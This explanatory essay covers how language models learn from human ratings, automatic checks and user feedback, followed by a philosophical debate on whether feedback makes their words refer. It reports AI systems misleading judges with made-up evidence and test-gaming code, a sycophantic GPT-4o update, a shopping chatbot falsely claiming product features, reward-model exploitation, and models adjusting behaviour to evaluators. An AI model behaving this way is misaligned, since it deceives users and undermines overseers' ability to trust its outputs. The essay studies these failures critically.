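In the first row, the share of wrong answers that judges caught fell from 59% to 35%. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the judges had not become lazier. But the trained models made up more believable evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted themselves less. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests a judge was likely to try. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the judge's own tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

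In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll identify a serious problem with these results. The code for the question-answering task cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in roughly 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

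The critics repeated the training with a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they removed the passages again but kept their other changes, the model hardly learned to do better than guessing. According to the critics, the original study's first author defended the missing passage by saying that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen all of it either. The critics reply that those judges had other aids.

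Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human judges. Still, the original figures probably exaggerate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The retest is some of the clearest evidence that what a judge can see matters. In both versions, a model of general human preferences supplied the reward. The language model learned to give correct answers when the reward model could see the passage, but learned very little about correctness when the reward model could not.

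### Rating advice before and after the outcome

Customers often can't check advice until they have acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied this with a chatbot that advises shoppers. They take their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth. The chatbot has a list of product features that the shopper can't see. The researchers varied whether the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, then counted how often a Llama 3 model claimed that it did:

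| What the chatbot's list shows | Claims to have the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The list doesn't say | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the list lacked the information, the original model told the shopper so 62.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% after training. As in the example of the judge who catches 60% of false answers, training had rewarded "I don't know" less than other answers.

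The model did not seem to have become confused about the products. The researchers estimated what it treated as true from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and compared these estimates with its claims. Their "Bullshit Index", which is 0 if the claims follow the estimates perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated, rose by about 0.29 after training. The model also more often made statements that were true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Before training, such a statement was associated with a loss of 0.49 in how useful the shopper's decision was, on a scale from −1 to 1, and after training the loss was 0.89.

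To produce the training data, a larger language model stood in for real shoppers and judged how satisfied they would be. Another model labelled the misleading statements, and when the researchers asked people to label some of them, the people rarely agreed with one another. The claims about product features are stronger evidence because the researchers could check them against the list. On a wider set of prompts, the increases in misleading language were much smaller.

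In an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same team explained why immediate ratings have this effect and tried to remove it. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating are

$$\text{immediate} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s,a), \qquad \text{after the outcome} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s,a)$$

*s* is a possible fact about the product, *a* is what the shopper does, and *U* is how well that turns out. *P* is the real probability of each fact, and *b* is what the shopper believes after talking to the chatbot. The chatbot can change *b* but not the product.

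Suppose a television has a 20% chance of having the screen a shopper needs. Buying the right television is worth 1, buying the wrong one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot promises that the screen is right and the shopper becomes 90% sure, the shopper expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 at the till, but the actual average is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. An honest answer leads the shopper to buy nothing, which is worth 0 both at the till and later. Immediate ratings therefore favour the false promise, while later ones favour honesty.

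Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate what happened after each purchase and collected the rating only then. They compared a chatbot trained this way with one trained on immediate ratings, in a study with 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating right after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
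| Their rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Decisions people regretted | 64% | 23% |

Nobody could have picked the better chatbot from the first row. The participants were real people, but they were given their shopping requirements, and the chatbot's replies came from a prepared set. The method also needs a simulation that gets the important consequences roughly right, which is much easier for advice on buying a television than for medical or career advice.

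### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after a few days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward.

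According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the users' ratings had probably made the problem worse, since they "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Its account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, including those to how the model used memory.

Before the release, the model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had specifically flagged sycophancy and no test measured it. OpenAI went with the users' positive response, which it later called "the wrong call". It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, realised by Sunday that something was wrong, and began to restore the old version on Monday.

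The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward. If people like being flattered, they will reward flattery in training and approve of it again in the trial. Users also have trouble noticing when an answer has merely confirmed their own mistake, whereas the workers in Sharma's experiment had no stake in the misconceptions they were judging.

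OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is similar to rating advice after the outcome, but it only helps if users eventually find out that the advice was bad, since those who never do may stay satisfied for years.

### What judges know, can check and later find out

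Ratings can contain a lot of information about the world. Most of the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment chose the truth over a very persuasive falsehood without looking anything up. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the labellers had the source text in front of them. Ratings carry information about truth only if judges approve true answers more often than the false ones the model actually gives. That depends partly on what the judges know, since they can only object to a mistake they recognise.

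How well ratings track the world also depends on how much time the judges have. In the question-answering task that Wen and colleagues used, judges had three minutes to weigh an argument from the model, and they got more than 40% of their verdicts wrong even before the training. The official answers were also human judgements, but much better ones, made by three to five people working without a time limit.

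Tools probably help judges too. The students who could run the programs accepted fewer wrong answers than the readers did, both before and after the models' training, although the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. When the researchers trained models on correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, the answers improved and misled people far less often. A developer can automate much of that checking for programs, but someone still has to judge an essay or personal advice.

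Later outcomes can reveal what no judge could have known at the time, but only about the choice a person made. In the shopping study, only people who bought something learned whether it met their needs. If a chatbot wrongly talks a customer out of a good product, the customer may never discover the mistake, so ratings collected after the outcome could still favour advice that is too cautious.

### Models that adapt to the grader

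Judges also have to keep up with the models. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games, made this a theme of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by warning of a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), one reason is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and they are learning to game the grading.

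In the example of the judge who catches 60% of false answers, training made the answers that got through more common without the model needing any information about the judge. Christiano also worries about models that recognise when somebody is testing them. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that he told his audience AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for. Such a model could be honest with a strict judge and less honest with a user who will never check. Even perfectly accurate ratings would then describe only how the model behaves when it expects a rating.

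In an interview later that month, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said he expected better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, under human control. The experiments with shoppers and readers can't test that estimate, because they relied on comparing ratings with a known right answer, and researchers would have no known right answer for work that no person can check.

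## What do models learn from now besides text and hired judges?

Developers now use automatic checks, called verifiable rewards, for much of the training in mathematics and programming. For example, a program can compare a model's answer to a maths problem with the right one. A fluent argument can persuade a judge to accept a wrong answer, but it doesn't affect the program's result. Developers also train models on the results of tasks done with tools, and researchers have begun to use what ordinary users write when an answer disappoints them.

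### Checking the answer instead of judging it

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of this kind of training in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with a base model and gave it no demonstrations. For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 attempts, each with some reasoning followed by a final answer. A program compared the maths answers with known solutions and ran the code on prepared tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but no part of the reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

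The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does without PPO's value function. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Here *r* is the reward and *A* determines how strongly training pushes the model towards an attempt or away from it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If 12 are correct, each correct attempt gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every attempt is average, so the rewards don't push the model either way.

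A very hard question is therefore often useless, because a model that solves it 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of solving it at least once in the 16 attempts. The method also gives every token in an attempt the same push, so it reinforces faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number.

Over about 5.3 million training attempts, the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school maths students. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, it scored 86.7%. Its reasoning grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although it got no direct reward for checking. Unlike the AI judge in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a check on the final answer doesn't penalise false starts.

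### Where DeepSeek kept preferences

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning. For the model it released as DeepSeek-R1, the company started again from the same base model and alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Open-ended requests (ArenaHard, judged by GPT-4) |
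|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1 after imitating a few thousand examples of readable reasoning | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| After reinforcement learning focused on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| After imitating selected answers, including general writing | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| After reinforcement learning with both checks and reward models | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

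The reasoning stage raised the maths score by 15 points and did little for the other two. The last stage raised those two much more than the maths score. Part of its gain on ArenaHard may come from DeepSeek's preference data, because the model that judged the training pairs used ArenaHard's prompt format.

That judge was DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model. It compared the answers in each pair four times, in random order, and the researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. For safety, they used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. So the "human preferences" in this stage reached the model largely through AI feedback. The researchers used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit the reward model when they used them for longer. They also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which made its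 reasoning slightly less accurate but easier to read.

DeepSeek's next generation depends even less on human labels. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trains specialist models for different areas. The final model then writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. Automatic checks still supply the reward for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek has replaced the usual reward model with the language model itself, which judges answers against written criteria. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train the model both to answer and to judge, and says a small, varied set of human annotations is enough.

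### Acting and seeing what happens

A check can also score the result of a whole series of actions. For example, a model might receive a faulty program and tools for editing and running it. It changes a line, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again, and at the end a set of tests determines the reward. The error message reaches the model as text, but it depends on what the model has just done to the program, unlike a web page that existed before training.

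DeepSeek-R1 could not use tools such as a calculator or a search engine, and its developers did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long. By September 2026, tool use and software engineering had become the centre of the company's work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model trained with the same methods as V4, where the only substantive changes to post-training were in the data. DeepSeek built automated systems to create tasks and the environments in which the model attempts them, then steadily increased the number of tasks and attempts. The finished model can build a web page, look at a picture of the result and correct the page.

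DeepSeek's model matches leading closed models on several standard tests of agents, but not on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. We can't tell from these results how much the new tasks contributed, because DeepSeek also changed the model's design and pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens of text and images.

The environment can include people, or models that simulate them. *UserRL* (2025) trains models in eight environments with simulated users. Scoring the whole conversation worked better than assigning different rewards to each turn, and in some evaluations the skills carried over to real users.

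### Learning from dissatisfied users

Real users often explain what was wrong with an answer without being asked. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, the user tried again and added feedback, such as a request for more detail. Only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were attempts to get a better answer to an earlier request.

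The researchers had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters use these messages to rewrite answers, then used DPO to train it towards the rewrites and away from the originals. Ten people compared answers from the trained and original models and preferred the trained model's 72.6% of the time.

But most of the improvement did not depend on what the users had said. In an automated comparison with ChatGPT's answers, the original Llama model won 32.5% of the time, the model trained on rewrites that used the feedback won 52.0%, and a model trained on rewrites produced without it won 46.3%. The experiment may understate the value of feedback, because the users were complaining about ChatGPT's replies, which the researchers had replaced with new ones from Llama.

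Filtering also mattered a great deal. Without reward models to remove poor data, training on the rewrites improved scores by only about 3 points.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because users tended to praise a model for going along with something it should have refused. Complaints were more useful, but not consistently. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests from WildChat, with or without the user's complaint, and trained small models to imitate those answers. On a test of 80 short questions, a Mistral model scored 6.3 out of 10 when trained on answers that used the complaints and 5.8 when trained on answers that didn't. On longer, more detailed requests, using the complaints lowered its score from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that a model trained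 to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the fault lies partly with the AI judges used in such tests. They planted errors in good answers, for instance by reversing a cause and its effect, and asked two models to improve the answers with or without feedback. They then did the same with complaints from real conversations. The last column covers only the cases in which the version written with feedback fixed the problem and the other version didn't:

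| Answers and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | AI judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The evidence is stronger for the planted errors than for the real complaints, because the model that judged whether each problem had been fixed agreed well with human annotators on the planted errors but poorly on the complaints. The researchers used the feedback only to revise answers, so they haven't shown that training on it would produce a better model.

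Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly between Qwen's answers 87.7% of the time for problems it could fix unaided, but only 72.2% of the time for problems it had needed feedback to fix. A model that judges its own training, as in DeepSeek-V4, could therefore be least reliable on the problems where it most needs correction.

Even a justified complaint may not apply to other users. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a model trained on that correction might give everyone vegan recipes. By the researchers' automated count, only 48% of the real feedback would apply to all users with the same question.

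Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use follow-up messages without a reward model or a separate judge. Their method compares the probability of each token in the original answer with its probability once the model has seen the user's next message:

$$A_i = \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

*x* is the conversation so far, *y* is the answer and *o* is the user's reaction. In one example, the user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. Suppose the model gave the extra words a probability of 0.60 before the complaint and 0.06 after it. The log of the ratio is ln(0.06/0.60), or about −2.3, so training makes those words less likely. The probability of the "yes" at the start might rise from 0.50 to 0.60, which gives about 0.18, so training makes it slightly more likely.

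The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on every test, for example from 83.9% to 85.0% at following instructions. Qwen3-4B improved more on a test of general helpfulness but lost 1.2 points on hard maths and programming questions.

Here the user's complaint changes the probability of the answer that came before it. The complaint is text, but the model doesn't learn to predict it. Learning to predict complaints would make the model better at writing them.

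### Judging in advance and judging by results

A user who reports that a program crashed has done something that a hired judge often doesn't do, which is to try it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), two leading researchers in reinforcement learning build a general argument on this difference. They call the usual kind of rating "human prejudgement", because the judge decides whether an answer is good before anyone has seen its consequences. They want rewards to come from the consequences instead, such as a student's exam results or the measured strength of a new material. (They call these rewards "grounded", which is a separate matter from referential grounding.)

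A person can still supply the reward, but for Silver and Sutton it matters whether they judge before or after experiencing the result. An expert who reads a cake recipe and approves it is prejudging, while someone who eats the cake and says it was good is reporting a consequence.

They argue that prejudgement limits what a model can learn, because the model can't discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. Their example of learning beyond that limit is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by human mathematicians over many years, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

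They set the limit too low when they write that models trained this way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Judges can often recognise a success that they couldn't have produced, such as the simulated robot's backflip in 2017. The models are still limited by what judges can recognise, and for a new drug or an economic policy, that may be very little before the results are in.

Automatic checks also depend on people, who must choose the problems, supply or approve the right answers, and decide which tests a program must pass. If the tests cover only simple cases, a model can learn to write programs that work only in those cases. People also designed the system that DeepSeek uses to create tasks automatically.

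Many goals have no such test. Zhao and colleagues give research reports, travel plans and creative writing as examples of work that needs human evaluation, and Guo and colleagues say they couldn't build a reliable reward for writing. A developer could wait to see whether a traveller enjoyed the trip, but that takes months and produces only one result, which may depend more on the weather than on the plan.

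Measured consequences can also be the wrong ones to reward. Silver and Sutton's list of possible rewards includes profit and "likes", and OpenAI believes that users' thumbs-up ratings helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. Silver and Sutton propose letting users guide the choice of reward. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward function might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's later satisfaction would adjust the combination. They expect a small amount of human feedback to direct a large amount of independent learning. They acknowledge that this can't guarantee good behaviour, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when systems act alone for long periods.

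Under this proposal, people would judge whether the system is measuring the right things, instead of judging each answer. They could still get it wrong, especially if the harm is slow to appear.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

The fivefold rise in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's maths score doesn't show that training gave it a new ability. The base model already got 15.6% of answers right. Guo and colleagues conclude that base models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning", and note that the pretraining text contained a lot of worked mathematics and code, including some answers written by OpenAI's models.

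In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues gave base models and models trained on verifiable rewards many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more of the problems with hundreds of attempts.

Training can raise a model's success rate on single attempts while reducing the number of problems it solves over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 2% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 80% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 1.5% to 40%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 99% chance of solving A and a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model still never solves B.

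Yue's results support the view that post-training mostly selects among existing abilities. Zhao and colleagues report that models can learn to reason from examples whose reasoning is wrong, which suggests that the examples bring out an ability instead of teaching it. The 2026 maths results from Vergara-Browne and colleagues only partly fit this view.

Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can give language models new abilities. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, reports that longer and more varied reinforcement learning let a small model solve some problems that its starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. Reinforcement learning can clearly create abilities in other kinds of program. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaZero, which found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

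The two descriptions are also hard to separate in long tasks. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 70% of the time will complete the whole task about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model will complete the task 82% of the time. It could already do each step before the training, but its ability to complete the task is, for practical purposes, new.

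Yue's and Nvidia's experiments used models that are small by 2026 standards and much less reinforcement learning than developers now use, so neither shows what is possible today. Later training can also build on a model's first success at a problem. If reinforcement learning makes a rare solution common, the model can combine it with other skills to reach solutions that were previously too unlikely to appear.

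### Five ways to correct a model

Developers now have several sources of correction, each with its own weaknesses:

| Source | What decides | What it depends on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The next token in an existing text | What people wrote and which texts developers chose | Rewards a common falsehood as readily as a truth |
| Human judgement | A person's opinion of an answer | The judge's knowledge, time and instructions | Rewards mistakes the judge misses, and flattery |
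| AI judgement | A model applying principles or criteria | That model's training and the wording of the criteria | Repeats one mistake across all the data, and misses problems the model can't solve itself |
| Automatic checks | A program | The quality of the answers or tests it uses | Accepts bad reasoning with a right answer, and can't assess work that has no test |
| Use in the world | What happens after somebody acts on an answer, or what they say about it | Which results developers measure, and how long they wait | Can be slow and noisy, and favours whatever is easy to measure |

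A programming assistant could learn from all five signals. It could predict existing code, write programs that reviewers like, satisfy a model's criteria, pass tests, and learn from whether customers keep the code or complain. These signals will sometimes conflict. If a program passes every test but the customer soon deletes it, the tests have left out something the customer cared about, and someone has to find out what before the next model trains on those tests.

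## Does feedback make a model's words refer to things in the world?

Judges, tests and customers all link a model's training to something besides text. Philosophers disagree about whether such a link can make the model's words refer to things, as "Paris" refers to a city. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it can, and training on human preferences is central to their case.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

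In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything by themselves, and not just to the people who read them. He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more characters, so the learner might discover which characters go together but never that one of them stands for a horse.

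Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of symbols. These numbers are less arbitrary than the shape of a character, since training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. But similarity between vectors doesn't connect them to anything in the world, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think Harnad's question arises again. They ask whether a model's internal states and words have intrinsic meaning, meaning that doesn't depend on an outsider's interpretation. A sentence in a letter has intrinsic meaning even if nobody ever reads it, whereas the same sentence traced in sand by ants, by chance, has only the meaning a passer-by might give it.

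Harnad's own solution relies on the senses and the body. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, explains that the word "apples" connects directly to apples for a speaker who can recognise and handle them. Research on dictionaries led him to estimate that someone who had learned about 1,000 words through such direct contact could learn all the others from definitions. A language model hasn't learned those first 1,000 words that way, and Harnad doesn't think RLHF can make up for this.

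Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the senses alone don't solve the problem either. If a system links the word "apple" to a stored picture, it has linked one representation to another, and something still has to make the picture represent an apple. They look for referential grounding in theories of how states of an animal's brain come to be about things.

### Carrying information and being there to carry it

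On these theories, a state must carry information about the thing it represents. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Some neurons in the visual cortex carry information about edges because they usually fire when an edge is in view. The brain must also use the information, for instance to find food.

Carrying information isn't enough to make a state a representation, because a representation can be wrong in a way that smoke can't. The second condition therefore concerns the state's function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive, which is why animals still have hearts. Likewise, the neurons have the function of detecting edges because evolution kept them for doing so. If an optical illusion makes them fire when there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene. Learning can also give a state a function, by keeping the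 state because of the information it carries.

Text can satisfy the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because what they have read and heard traces back to people who have. Coelho Mollo and Millière see language models as connected to the world in the same way. If uranium behaved differently, physicists would have written different things about it, and a model trained on their writing would have different parameters.

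The second condition is harder to satisfy. Pretraining keeps whatever helps predict the next token, including states that help a model repeat a popular falsehood, so a state's success doesn't seem to depend on how the world is.

### Training a model to be accurate

Preference training can change what counts as success. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, a model already follows instructions fairly well, and judges compare pairs of its answers only on which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. DPO then makes the more accurate answers more likely. Training now favours internal states that help the model answer accurately, and an answer's accuracy depends on the facts.

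When a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, one internal state might make "Sydney" more likely because that name often appears near "Australia", while another might make "Canberra" more likely because it carries information about where governments sit. If judges reward the right capital here and for many other countries, training will strengthen the second kind of state. That state then has the function of carrying information about capitals, and it misrepresents something if it helps to produce a wrong one.

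A model can therefore make many mistakes and still refer to things in the world. On this account, a false statement about Canberra describes Canberra incorrectly, which is only possible if the statement is about Canberra. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training for helpfulness and harmlessness may have a similar effect, since both depend on what happens outside the text. Accuracy is the clearest case, and they limit their conclusion about it to subjects where the training emphasised accuracy.

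Real feedback is more complicated than in this example. Neither InstructGPT's labellers nor Anthropic's judges in 2022 rewarded accuracy alone, and a state may survive because the KL penalty preserves it, not because it makes answers more accurate. The example shows how feedback could give a state the right function, but to show that this has happened in a particular model, researchers would have to find a state that became stronger, or survived, because it made answers more accurate.

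Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a model understands its words, has a mind or has any idea of what truth is. A system can represent something without knowing anything about it, as neurons that represent edges do.

### What prediction might do on its own

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes satisfy both conditions without any feedback. People can describe the same situation in an enormous number of ways, and memorising all the descriptions would take far more capacity than tracking the situation behind them. Training a model to predict text may therefore favour states that track the situation.

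Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. It received only lists of moves, with no rules or picture of the board, but its internal states came to encode each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. When researchers altered these states to flip a piece from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The model was therefore using these states, which had developed because they helped it predict legal moves.

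Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games are an unusually favourable case because they have fixed pieces and strict rules. Othello is also favourable because the list of moves completely determines the position, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a complicated pattern in the list. Ordinary writing doesn't determine the facts in this way, so a library full of books about uranium could be wrong about it.

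Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives a reason to doubt that prediction can be enough. A model trained on a large amount of text in a sophisticated artificial language whose words stand for nothing would probably learn to predict that text well and produce convincing new passages, but the passages would not be about anything. A defender of the pretraining argument can reply that this model fails the first condition, since no world shaped its text. That reply is fair, but the example still shows that a model can predict text well whether or not the text is about anything.

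A prompt may also provide a temporary standard of success. In one experiment, researchers gave a model several colour names with their numerical codes, then asked for the code of another colour. The right answer depends on what the colour is like, and Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the model may adopt the goal of giving that answer while it processes the prompt, without any change to its parameters.

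### Two models with the same weights

If a computer filled a new model with random numbers that happened to match a trained chatbot's parameters exactly, the two models would have the same probability of giving any particular answer. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the chatbot's words can refer to things in the world. They argue that nothing selected the copy's internal states for any function, so there is no basis for calling some of its answers correct and others incorrect. Even a little further training would begin to give those states a function.

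In a second version, a model goes through pretraining only, but by chance ends up with the same parameters as a model that also had preference training. Its words refer to things only as far as pretraining can make them. States that refer to something in the preference-trained model only because of feedback refer to nothing in this one.

So nobody could detect what feedback contributes to reference by testing a model's answers, or even by examining all its parameters. They would need to know how the model was made. Whether feedback contributes to reference is therefore a separate question from whether it teaches new abilities, since the lucky model has every ability of the ordinary one.

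Some readers will take the example as a reason to reject the theory, but the same difficulty arises for animals. Philosophers have discussed it for decades using the case of a man created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Supporters of these theories usually accept the consequence, because they think only a history can explain what a state is supposed to do.

### Can a small procedure make such a difference?

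Grindrod finds it odd that training on feedback, "a relatively marginal procedure", should decide whether a model's states are about anything. People started asking whether models use words meaningfully because the models wrote so well, and GPT-3 already did so before anyone trained it on feedback. The objection seems even stronger because feedback contains so much less information than the pretraining text.

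Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that this objection confuses why a model's states are about the world with why its writing is impressive. They use preference training to explain only the first. Many simple organisms have states that represent things, and a complicated system could produce impressive results without any such states. Feedback could therefore add little to a model's abilities and still introduce a standard of success that depends on the world.

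This answers the objection as Grindrod states it, but not a narrower one. Pretraining built nearly all of a chatbot's internal states, and feedback covers only some subjects. If only the states that feedback selected can refer, "Canberra" might refer because judges checked answers about capitals. The name of a village that never came up might not, even though the model uses both names in the same way.

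The difficulty would be smaller if feedback strengthened some general process for recalling facts, because that process would then have the same function when the model recalls facts about villages as when it recalls facts about capitals. The pretraining argument could fill some of the remaining gaps. We need experiments on models to find out how specific the effects of feedback are, because a philosophical theory can't settle that in advance.

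### Does the connection belong to the raters?

Cojocariu (2023 issue, published May 2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training selects a model's internal states but argues that it selects them for the wrong thing. A frog has to eat the flies it represents, so it goes hungry if its visual system responds to shadows instead. In RLHF, a rater compares an answer with her own beliefs, which come from her own experience, and the model receives only a number. Cojocariu writes that the model's history "borrows its world-connection from the raters".

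Coelho Mollo and Millière's uranium example shows that borrowing doesn't always prevent reference, since people also depend on others for most of what they can talk about. But the example concerns the first condition, how information reaches a speaker, while Cojocariu's objection mainly concerns the second. A better comparison might be a pupil who learns about uranium from a textbook and has a teacher mark the answers. Neither of them has ever seen uranium, and the teacher's judgement determines which beliefs the pupil keeps. Yet few people would deny that the pupil's beliefs are about uranium.

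Cojocariu could reply that the pupil has handled metal, felt heat and been ill, and understands the textbook through those experiences. A model has had no such contact. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that this complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference from the biological case, but they do not think it rules out reference. The disagreement is over whether a speaker needs direct contact with at least some things before any of its words can refer, as Harnad's estimate of 1,000 words implies.

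Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars to show the difference that contact with the world makes. Their language soon changes, because "outside" now means a lethal vacuum and "heavy" means something different in weaker gravity. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. According to Cojocariu, its associations would begin to change only when the settlers' writing entered its training data.

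This overlooks feedback. If the settlers rated the model's answers, the suggestion would get very low ratings, and training on them could stop the model from making it before anyone had written about Mars. Cojocariu would still attribute the change to the settlers' contact with Mars. But the model's behaviour would then depend on conditions on Mars, through people's reactions to what it said, as well as on text about Earth.

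### Tracking the facts or tracking the judges

The frog also differs from the model in that it gets nothing to eat when it snaps at a pellet, however much the pellet looks like a fly, while a model that convinces a judge of something false gets the full reward.

Suppose judges compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one true answer and one false one. They prefer the true answer in 950 pairs and, because they share a misconception, the false one in the other 50. An internal state that tracked the truth would favour the rewarded answer in 950 pairs, while one that tracked the judges' beliefs would favour it in all 1,000. The reward for following each state would differ only in the 50 pairs where the judges are wrong, and there it would be higher for the state that tracks their beliefs. If the judges could look things up and made only five mistakes, that state would have the advantage in only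 five pairs.

Which state a model develops also depends on what it learned in pretraining. Tracking the facts may be simpler than tracking the facts plus various human errors. But the training text contains a lot of evidence about what people believe, which a model could use if judges reward common mistakes.

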